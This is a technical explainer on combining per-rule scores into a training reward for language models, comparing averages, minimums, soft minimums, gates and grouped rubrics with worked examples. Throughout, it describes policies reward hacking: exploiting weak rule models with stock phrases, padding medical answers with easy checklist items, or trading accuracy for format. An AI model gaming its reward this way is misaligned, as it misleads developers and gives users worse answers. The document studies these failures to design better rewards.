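# Minimum and soft-minimum aggregation of rule scores, and exploitation of the weakest rule model

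## Rule scores, averages and minimums

Minimum aggregation is a way of training a language model on several written rules at once. Each response gets a separate score for each rule, and the lowest score becomes the reward. A *rule* can be a principle in a constitution (a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave) or a criterion in a rubric (a checklist for judging answers to a task). Soft-minimum aggregation is a smoother version that gives low scores more weight without discarding the rest. The common alternative is to average the scores, which lets a model make up for breaking one rule by doing well on others. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it also makes the reward depend on a single score, which can be wrong because the models that produce the scores make mistakes.

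### The training loop

The underlying method is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes responses to a prompt. A scoring system rates the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-rated ones more likely.

When the standard is a set of written rules, a *rule model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the *rule score*, for how well the response meets one rule. The rule model may be a classifier trained on human labels, a preference model trained on comparisons between responses, or a judge, which is a general-purpose language model with the rule in its instructions. One network can score responses on many rules if it takes the text of the rule as an input. Some requirements don't need a learned model. For *Jais 3* (2026), a language model built around Arabic, ordinary programs compute all the rewards, including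 a penalty for letters in the wrong script.

From here on, a higher rule score always means better compliance. Published rubrics often break this convention because they include items for bad behavior. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), for example, a high score on a negatively weighted item means that the bad behavior is present. In a weighted sum, the negative weight makes such a score lower the total. A plain minimum has no weights, so a developer has to replace the score with one minus the score first. Otherwise the best-behaved responses would get the lowest rewards.

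In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them against that prompt's own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version of the method, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion. The researchers added up the verdicts, with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones, and divided by the total weight. The training algorithm used the result as the response's reward when updating the policy.

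The *aggregation* is the function that combines the rule scores into one reward. A developer can replace it without changing the rule models. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses this separation to compare aggregations. Each one receives the same judge's scores for the same response, so any difference between the trained policies comes from how the scores were combined.

Training makes a response more likely when its *advantage* is positive and less likely when it is negative. The advantage measures how far the response's reward lies above or below some comparison. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm Gunjal and colleagues used, takes the comparison from the other responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and usually divides by the group's spread. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, normally uses a second network to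 predict how much reward to expect. Under GRPO, a response with a reward of 0.6 can therefore become more or less likely, depending on whether the group's average is below or above 0.6.

Many training runs also keep the policy close to its starting point. To compute the reward, *AutoRule* (2025) averages yes-or-no verdicts on a list of rules, adds a score from a general reward model, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the original model's.

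### One response, two rewards

Suppose a health assistant has three rules: answer the question, use plain language, and tell the user to seek urgent care when the symptoms call for it. The policy writes a response that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on these rules, respectively. The minimum is 0.2, but the average is 0.67, which is a fairly high reward for a response that may have failed to tell a user who needed urgent care to seek it.

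The *binding rule* for a response is the rule with the lowest score, which here is the urgent-care rule. Under the minimum, the binding rule alone sets the reward. *Compensation* means making up for a low score on one rule with high scores on others, which the average allows in full and the minimum rules out.

The effect on training appears when the response is compared with others. In this invented group of three responses, each advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, before any division by the spread.

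| Response | Answers the question | Plain language | Urgent care | Average | Advantage under the average | Minimum | Advantage under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | +0.08 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.01 | 0.60 | +0.23 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

With the same rule models and scores, GRPO reinforces response A the most when the reward is the average score but discourages it the most when the reward is the minimum. Using the minimum reinforces B instead, a mediocre response with no serious failure.

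The *soft minimum* gives response A a reward somewhere between 0.2 and 0.67. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) tested a version that takes a weighted average of the scores, using exponentials of the scores as weights so that the lowest score weighs the most. A *temperature* setting controls how uneven the weights are. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on the binding rule and the result is the minimum. At a high temperature, the weights even out and the result is the average, so high scores can again fully compensate for low ones.

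Other methods fall between the average and the minimum. One of the functions on Williams's list multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, which gives response A about 0.55. The instruction-following reward for *Jais 3* starts from the fraction of constraints satisfied, subtracts penalties, and caps the result if any of four severe failures occurs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training mostly in medicine, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is exactly the minimum within the group. The reward is still a weighted sum across groups, so credit for one group can offset a failure in another.

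### Where the minimum comes from

The idea is much older than language models. In decision theory, the *maximin* rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other option. MacTutor, an archive of the history of mathematics, credits the statistician Abraham Wald with introducing the equivalent principle of minimizing the maximum risk, though historians disagree about how much he owed to John von Neumann's work of 1928. The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls described it as choosing a society as if your enemy were going to assign your place in it. He did not think it a good rule for most decisions, but he thought it made sense when the guaranteed minimum was acceptable and the alternatives risked unacceptable outcomes. The economist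 John Harsanyi replied that people who don't know their future place should treat every place as equally likely and choose the society with the highest average utility. Economists attach Rawls's name to ranking societies by their worst-off member, and Williams uses "Rawlsian social welfare function" as another name for the minimum over rule scores, with rules in place of people. Scores for individual rules had entered language-model training two years before Williams's work, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained one classifier to score their dialogue agent Sparrow on any of 23 rules, and used the mean of those scores in its reward rather than the minimum.

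The analogy with Rawls is incomplete because he treats the position of the worst-off as a fact about a society, whereas a rule score is an estimate, and training can exploit its errors.

### Two opposed expectations

The reason to use the minimum is that it stops the policy from offsetting a low score on one rule with high scores on others. A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed weight, however hard it is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the effect on a medical checklist. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated, yet the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost no effort. Training then favors adding many easy items. As a result, one such policy answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters that failed both of the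 physicians' criteria for the case. The minimum does not reward this. Raising either of response A's 0.9s to 1.0 leaves its reward at 0.2, and only a better score on urgent care can increase it.

Taking the minimum removes the reward for a bad trade, but it doesn't by itself teach the policy to follow the hard rule. If all the responses in a group score equally badly on that rule, and it is the lowest score for each of them, they receive the same reward. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, however much the responses differ in other ways. Williams also worries that optimizing the worst case can produce overly conservative policies that pass up worthwhile trade-offs between objectives. A response that scores 0.2 on all three rules gets the same reward as response A, which would make little sense for many sets of rules.

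The opposite expectation is that the minimum leads the policy to exploit the rule model that is easiest to fool. *Exploitation* means raising a rule score by taking advantage of an error in the rule model, without complying better with the rule. Suppose the urgent-care model gives a high score to any response that contains the words "seek medical help", even if they appear in a stock closing line after an answer that tells the user not to worry. The policy can then raise its score by adding that line. Exploitation differs from compensation, which can happen when every rule score is correct and the only fault is in how the scores are combined.

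If exploitation goes far enough, it leads to *overoptimization*, which is training past the point where a higher reward still means better responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and later fell. More training data for the small reward model gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

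In the analysis by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026), the distance a policy should move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds the same fixed amount to that distance.

Both studies optimized against one reward model at a time, so applying their results to a minimum over several is an inference. Suppose an error raises response A's urgent-care score from 0.2 to 0.5. The average of the three scores rises by 0.1, but the minimum rises by 0.3. The policy therefore gains three times as much from the same error under the minimum, and it can keep gaining this way until another rule's score becomes the lowest. If the urgent-care model had little training data, the policy may quickly use up the small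 amount of optimization that model can tolerate.

The same arithmetic also favors the minimum in one respect: the policy gains nothing from an error in a rule model unless that model gives the lowest score, whereas under the average it gains from errors in every rule model. The minimum puts pressure on the lowest-scoring rule, which may not be the rule with the least robust model. A rule can score low because the policy really does break it, even when the program scoring it is very hard to fool, and the developer wants pressure on that rule. An easily fooled model that scores tone, on the other hand, may give every response 0.9 and never set the minimum. The danger arises when the lowest-scoring rule also has the least robust model, which can happen for ordinary reasons. Glaese and colleagues collected less data on some of their rules to protect the well-being of their human raters, and Sparrow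 did worse on those rules when people tried to make it break them. The researchers suspected that the limited data was one of several causes. A sensitive rule can in this way end up with both frequent violations and a poorly trained rule model.

Using many rule models also gives less protection against error than their number suggests. In an *ensemble*, several models score the same thing, and their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble guards against error because a bad response gets a high reward only if every member overrates it. Taking the lowest score across different rules doesn't give this protection, because each rule usually has only one model, and the plain-language model doesn't assess whether the user needed an ambulance.

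When the policy learns to exploit one rule's model, that model returns high scores, and a different rule then sets the minimum. The policy may still be breaking the first rule, but the reward won't show it. Detecting this requires a *held-out judge*, a second evaluator that never supplies the training reward. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, for instance, the model Qwen3-8B scores responses during training and the larger Qwen3-32B does the final evaluation.

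## Deciding which rules must not be traded away

If a developer takes the minimum over all rule scores, a clumsy sentence can lower the reward as much as a missed emergency. Averaging the scores instead lets the policy make up for a missed emergency with clear sentences. Most sets of rules include both critical requirements and minor ones, so before choosing how to combine the scores, the developer has to decide which rules must not be traded away.

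### When a sum lets the policy drop a rule

A weighted sum protects a rule whose weight is large enough. If every verdict is yes or no, and the policy can satisfy several easy rules by giving up on a hard one, doing so raises the reward whenever the weights of the easy rules add up to more than the weight of the hard one. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones, so two important criteria or four optional ones outweigh an essential one. For graded scores, the same comparison holds once each weight is multiplied by the change in its rule's score.

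Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's average score for responses that satisfy a criterion and for those that don't. The gap varies by criterion, and a criterion with a small gap moves the total less than its weight suggests.

Within a few training steps, a policy can learn to sacrifice one reward for larger gains in others. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems using the equally weighted sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct final answer, the required format and controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the policy learned to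 write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Subtracting accuracy from the total shows that the other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

All three rewards measured what they were supposed to measure, so this was compensation rather than exploitation. It was also hard to reverse, because once answers of this kind filled the groups, GRPO had few correct responses left to reinforce.

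### Changing the weights

Giving accuracy more weight recovered only part of the accuracy lost under equal weights. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Average accuracy on three sets of test problems was 45.9%, compared with 37.5% under equal weights and 55.9% for the untrained model. The new weights fall just short of ensuring that a correct answer always outscores a wrong one, because a wrong answer with perfect format and length earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that fails on both.

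Their own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), is still a weighted sum, but it recalculates the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average lags behind the others, if its scores vary a lot, or if it has stopped improving. Let *m* be a reward's running average, *M* the mean of those averages over all the rewards, *s* the reward's standard deviation and *d* the latest change in *m*. With the default settings, AMRP computes a priority *U* for each reward:

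*U* = ln(1 + exp(5(*M* − *m*))) × (1 + *s*/*m*) × ln(1 + exp(−5*d*))

It then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1. Because AMRP multiplies the three factors, a reward gets the most weight when all of them are high. With the average rewards from step 40 of the failed run, when format and length were each at about 0.94, the first factor alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each.

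Yuan and colleagues report these averages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Accuracy doubled relative to the others, fixed | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP gave the best accuracy but much lower format and length scores. Its mean across the three scores was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for fixed equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so responses often reached the generation limit before closing the required format tags. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, AMRP raised accuracy from 6.8% to 32.0%, while the format score fell from 93.4 to 42.7. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6%, and the format and length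 scores stayed near 97.

Whether the result for Qwen3-4B is an improvement depends on how the output is used. A student reading the solution can ignore a missing tag, but a program that extracts the answer from the tags can't use a correct answer without them. In that case, format is one of the requirements that the policy must not trade away.

AMRP also gave large gains on question answering with citations, where the policy could trade correctness for citation quality. The mean of the two scores rose from 51.0 to 59.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 59.2 to 75.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain was under one point for both models in open-ended chat, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly improved together, so the policy had little opportunity to trade one for another.

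Adaptive weights handle rare but severe violations poorly. AMRP sets weights from averages over many responses and applies the same weights to every response in a training step. If the policy breaks a safety rule once in a hundred responses, the rule's average score is about 0.99, so it gets little weight. The response that breaks the rule can then make up the lost reward with high scores on other rules. A minimum is computed separately for each response, so the ninety-nine good responses don't raise the reward of the bad one.

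### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a different repair, which keeps the sum but changes what is summed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO for 300 steps, using batches of 64 prompts, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, under criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score under separate HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. Doubao-mini supplied the training rewards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures.

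Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early. In repeat runs with saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

Their method, ProRubric, reorganizes the checklist before training. A language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's score whatever else the response contains. A response earns the combined weight of a group's criteria only if it meets all of them and the failure clause doesn't apply.

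In one training prompt, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original checklist has 32 criteria, which ProRubric sorts into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the examinations to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20).

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose a group has three criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a sum, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward in proportion to that criterion's weight. In a group, the gain is proportional to the probability that the other two criteria hold. That probability is 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.18 for either easy one, so the same small increase raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much on the hard criterion.

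The researchers checked the incentives before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
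| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer scores more than six points higher if it drops its key recommendation and names one more item. Grouping removes most of the gain from naming items, but none of the three rewards penalizes the missing recommendation much, probably because many of the original answers had already failed the group it belonged to and had no credit there to lose.

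Each training result below is the average of three runs. Every row except the untrained model starts from the same medical criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Criteria grouped word for word, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
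| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for a group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

The word-for-word grouping is the cleanest comparison because it changes how the criteria combine without changing their text. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. Shorter answers didn't explain the gain. Halving the response limit under the weighted sum made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1.

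These results are weaker evidence for a minimum than they first appear. A version that gave each group partial credit, from 0 to 3, did about as well as the strict one. So did a judge that read the whole checklist and returned a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers therefore don't claim that requiring all criteria to hold is the best way to combine them. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. In the grouped versions, the judge read a group's text and returned one verdict for the whole group, so the experiment never took a minimum over the outputs of separate rule models, each with its own errors.

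Every version in the table also scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The untrained model is hard to beat on that measure but easy to beat on coverage, because its short, cautious answers left out most of the checklist items. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

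ProRubric still lets high scores in some groups compensate for a low score in another, and the researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to this. In the car-accident example, a response that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75% of the reward. Even if recognizing the emergency matters most, ProRubric only makes that rule harder to trade away, not impossible.

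One result, however, suggests that a sum can protect a requirement if the checklist states it directly and gives it a very large weight. The researchers added a single criterion to the original checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it the weight of an average ProRubric group. The reward was still a plain weighted sum, but appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as with grouping. Tripling the weights of scattered critical criteria had neither stated the requirement directly nor given it a very large weight. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

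### What an all-or-nothing reward costs

With yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum is 1 if a response meets every rule and 0 if it breaks any. This all-or-nothing reward suits some tasks well. For example, a user who asks for 100 words in French has little use for a response of the right length in English. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion. Its conversations have about six to ten criteria each on average.

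In training, however, such a reward produces many ties. When ProRubric put all its criteria into one group, all eight responses received the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sampled response groups. These ties give GRPO no learning signal. Coverage ended 1.5 points lower than when the criteria were split into several groups, although appropriateness was no worse.

Suppose that a policy meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently. It meets all 30 in about 4% of its responses, so in about 71% of groups of eight responses, none succeeds and all eight tie. If the developer splits the same criteria into five sets of six, the policy meets every criterion in a given set 53% of the time, and all eight responses get the same verdict on that set less than 1% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but adding a rule to an all-or-nothing set still makes success rarer.

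Turning graded scores into yes-or-no verdicts loses information even before any minimum is taken. Fan and colleagues had a judge score sets of candidate responses, then averaged each response's scores over the criteria. Graded scores put 75.3% of the sets in entirely the right order, compared with 31.4% when the same scores were converted to yes or no. A tie between a better and a worse response counted as an error. A minimum over graded scores avoids many ties because it can distinguish a response whose worst score is 0.4 from one whose worst score is 0.1.

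A *gate* is a related design that sets the reward to zero, or withholds part of it, unless a hard requirement holds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum that drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Repetition loops and language mixing also set it to zero. The other criteria can refine the ranking of acceptable responses but can't raise an unacceptable one above zero. The drawback is that all failing responses tie at zero, including those that nearly passed.

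*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a gate to train agents that search for information. Only responses with a correct final answer receive the additional rubric reward for how well the evidence supports the answer. When the researchers gave that reward to every response, some wrong answers received positive advantages in groups with few correct ones, which happened often at the start of training.

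### A minimum over one principle

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) puts an actual minimum into the reward but applies it to only one of its three principles, which are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The paper turns these principles into 167 questions for a judge, grouped into 40 narrower *dimensions*, such as child safety or clarity. Some questions are yes-or-no gates for serious violations. The rest ask for a letter grade, which the researchers convert to a number from 1 for an A to −1 for an F.

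The reward combines the answers in three stages. Within a dimension, a failed gate gives −1, and otherwise the lowest grade becomes the dimension's score. Within a principle, the score is the average over its dimensions. The final formula is

reward = min(harmlessness, average of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness)

Suppose a response scores 1 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness. The average is 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43. The reward is the minimum of −0.5 and 0.43, which is −0.5, so the perfect helpfulness score and good honesty score don't raise it.

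The protection covers only harmlessness. If the scores are 1 for helpfulness, −0.5 for honesty and 1 for harmlessness, the average and the reward are both 0.5. A dishonest response can earn a fairly good reward by being helpful and harmless. Harmlessness sets the reward only when its score is lower than the average of the other two. When it is higher, a high score on any of the three principles can offset a low score on another.

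Averaging over dimensions also weakens the protection from below. If a response fails the gate on child safety and gets the top score on the other 13 harmlessness dimensions, its harmlessness score is 12/14, or 0.86. With helpfulness 1 and honesty 0.8, the reward is also 0.86. If the other dimensions are perfect, eight of the 14 have to fail before harmlessness becomes negative. A seriously harmful response would probably fail several at once, and the judge can skip questions that don't apply, which gives each remaining failure more weight. But a developer who wants one failed gate to be decisive still needs to take the minimum over the harmlessness dimensions as well as over the principle.

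Dineen and colleagues used QA-LIGN to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had no earlier safety training. The training data was 1,600 harmful requests. After 100 steps, attacks succeeded on 18.7% of the prompts in six safety benchmarks. With DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without rule scores, the rate was 34.9% after 100 steps and 18.4% after 800. The QA-LIGN model refused 0.67% of 200 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the 100-step DPO model.

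The experiments don't isolate the effect of the minimum. The researchers never replaced it with an average while keeping the rest of the system the same, and DPO differs from QA-LIGN in its training data and algorithm as well as its reward. QA-LIGN also has the policy write a draft, criticize it and revise it, with a large bonus for improvement. If *R*₁ is the draft's score and *R*₂ the revision's, the total for an improved answer is 11*R*₂ − 9*R*₁. A draft at −0.5 followed by a revision at 0.5 gets 10, while a draft and revision both at 0.5 get 1. This bonus may have shaped the policy more than the minimum did. It also rewards bad drafts that the policy then repairs, and the researchers found that harmful content persisted in the drafts, although they expected longer training to remove it.

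### Where a minimum does harm

Some tasks call for breadth, and in those a missing item should lower the score only by its own share. ResearchQA tests whether answers to scholarly questions cover the points that a rubric lists. With Qwen3-4B, ProRubric scored 61.1 on it and the weighted sum scored 62.9. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 64.9 and 65.8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the gap to answers that summarized the main research methods and left out niche ones. The differences are small, and for the 4B model the variation between training runs is about as large as the gap. The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because an all-or-nothing reward treats a survey that covers 19 of 20 topics like one that covers none.

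The effect of the weighted sum also varies by domain. On a common set of criteria for directness, fit, concision and care with claims, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. A developer working on a task like writing therefore has less reason to abandon it.

Conflicts between rules create a different problem. Suppose a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, and each principle is scored from −1 to 1. A proper refusal might get −1 for helpfulness and 1 for both honesty and harmlessness. A full answer might get 1 for both helpfulness and honesty and −1 for harmlessness. The plain minimum is −1 in both cases, so the right response gets the same reward as the worst one. A vague answer that scores 0 on helpfulness and harmlessness would beat both.

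QA-LIGN's formula correctly ranks the refusal above the full answer in this case. The refusal earns 0.33, the average of its three scores, and the full answer earns −1. The formula works because it puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. Taking the minimum can't set that priority, so the developer has to decide it in advance.

Some rules conflict because space or effort is limited, as when long reasoning left the mathematics policy no room to close its tags. In these cases, the minimum favors a compromise. If each gain on one rule causes an equal loss on another, the minimum is highest where the two scores are equal. That may be sensible for thoroughness and brevity, but not for two rules of unequal importance. Yuan and colleagues say they have not yet tested strongly conflicting rewards.

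### A procedure for sorting the rules

The following procedure sorts rules into *hard requirements*, which belong under a minimum or a gate, and *tradeable qualities*, which belong in an average. It combines the designs above, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. For each rule, write a response that breaks it and does everything else perfectly. If nobody would accept that response, the rule is a candidate hard requirement. For the health assistant, an excellent explanation that fails to send a heart-attack patient to hospital is unacceptable, while correct advice in heavy jargon is merely worse than it could be. Tone, completeness and style usually end up as tradeable qualities.

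2. Test whether the current sum already protects the candidate. Take some of the untrained policy's responses, remove the part that satisfies the rule, add a few cheap items that other rules reward, and compare the rewards. Include a rewording that keeps the meaning, to see how much the scores move by chance. If removing the protected part always costs clearly more than the cheap items bring in, a minimum may be unnecessary.

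3. Look for prompts on which two candidates conflict or one doesn't apply. A rule about urgent care should give a full score, or drop out of the calculation, when the symptoms are harmless. Otherwise it will hold down the reward of a perfectly good answer about a common cold. Where two rules really do conflict, decide which takes precedence and rewrite the other with an exception. If the developer can't decide, neither rule is ready to go under a minimum.

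4. Group criteria only if failing one makes the others worthless. In the car-accident example, ProRubric's group for recognizing the emergency also fails if the response omits the advice not to eat or drink. That advice matters before surgery, but a response that sends the user to hospital without it is much better than one that calls the pain harmless. The advice could go in a separate group. The automatic checks in ProRubric confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the groups make medical sense, so a person with the relevant expertise should read them. If one criterion is a prerequisite for another and the reverse isn't true, a dependency graph like the one in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* fits better than a group.

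5. Score several responses to each of a sample of prompts, and count how often all the responses to a prompt get the same reward. If ties are common, use graded scores in place of yes-or-no verdicts, split large groups or move the least important criteria back to the average.

6. Combine the two sets so that the hard requirements limit the reward and the tradeable qualities rank whatever remains. One way is to extend QA-LIGN's formula and take the minimum of the lowest hard-requirement score and the average of all the scores. Suppose that urgent care is the health assistant's only hard requirement. Response A from the earlier table, with its 0.2 for urgent care, still gets 0.2. A response that scores 0.9 for answering the question, 0.3 for plain language and 0.9 for urgent care gets 0.7, its average, where a minimum over all three rules would give it 0.3 for its jargon.

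## Tracing which rule receives the training pressure

Under the minimum, a response's reward is the score of its lowest-scoring rule. It is only loosely true that all the training pressure goes to that rule, because the policy learns from comparisons between whole responses.

### From the derivative to the update

The derivative of the reward with respect to one rule score is the amount the reward changes per unit of change in that score. With *k* rules, every derivative of the average is 1/*k*. The derivative of the minimum is 1 for the binding rule and 0 for all the others. If a response scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, raising the 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.1 to the minimum and 0.033 to the average. When two rules tie for the lowest score, raising only one of them adds nothing, while lowering either one reduces the reward. (The soft minimum replaces this abrupt change with a gradual one.)

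These derivatives would describe training directly if the algorithm carried the gradient back through the rule models and into the response. PPO and GRPO don't do this. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, a frozen judge scores each response with the help of a source passage that the policy never sees, and the policy gets back only a reward. For a group of responses *y*₁ to *y*ₙ to a prompt *x*, the core of a GRPO update is

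update ∝ *A*₁∇log π(*y*₁|*x*) + … + *A*ₙ∇log π(*y*ₙ|*x*)

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy writes *y* given *x*, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and *A* is the advantage. The rule scores affect the update only through the advantages. *SetGRPO* (2026) notes that each advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. In PPO, the rule scores also enter only through the reward.

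The minimum therefore acts by changing which of the sampled responses count as better. For the response that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the derivative points toward a version of the text that scores higher on the third rule. If the policy never sampled that version, GRPO can't reinforce it and can only make the existing response more or less likely.

### One group worked in full

This example uses the health assistant's three rules again, with a new group of four responses. This time, the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of responses. *CompoWorld* (2026), a study of training agents on tasks that span several software services, uses the same formula.

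| Response | Answers the question | Plain language | Urgent care | Average | Advantage under the average | Minimum | Advantage under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.667 | +0.73 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.567 | −0.73 | 0.5 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.700 | +1.21 | 0.4 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.533 | −1.21 | 0.2 | −1.34 |

The four averages have a mean of 0.617 and a standard deviation of 0.0687, so B's advantage is (0.567 − 0.617) / 0.0687, or about −0.73. The four minimums have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.112, so B's advantage is (0.5 − 0.35) / 0.112, or about +1.34. The average ranks C highest and discourages B, while the minimum ranks B highest. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the values depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by one less than the number of responses would shrink every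 advantage by 13% without changing their order.

We can also work out what this does to each rule. Suppose the policy initially writes each of the four responses 25% of the time, and one update moves each probability by one percentage point per unit of advantage. Under the minimum, B's probability rises to 26.34% and D's falls to 23.66%. The policy's expected score on each rule then changes as follows, in thousandths of a point:

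| Rule | Change under the average | Change under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | +4.6 | −1.3 |
| Plain language | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Urgent care | +5.8 | +6.3 |

Urgent care is the binding rule in three of the four responses, and it improves the most under the minimum. But it improves only slightly faster than under the average, which already reinforces C, the response with the best urgent-care score. The bigger change is in how well the policy answers the question, the rule that never binds. The average improves it, while the minimum makes it slightly worse because B has the weakest answer in the group. When a rule's derivative is 0, the reward does nothing to stop its score from drifting down until it becomes the lowest.

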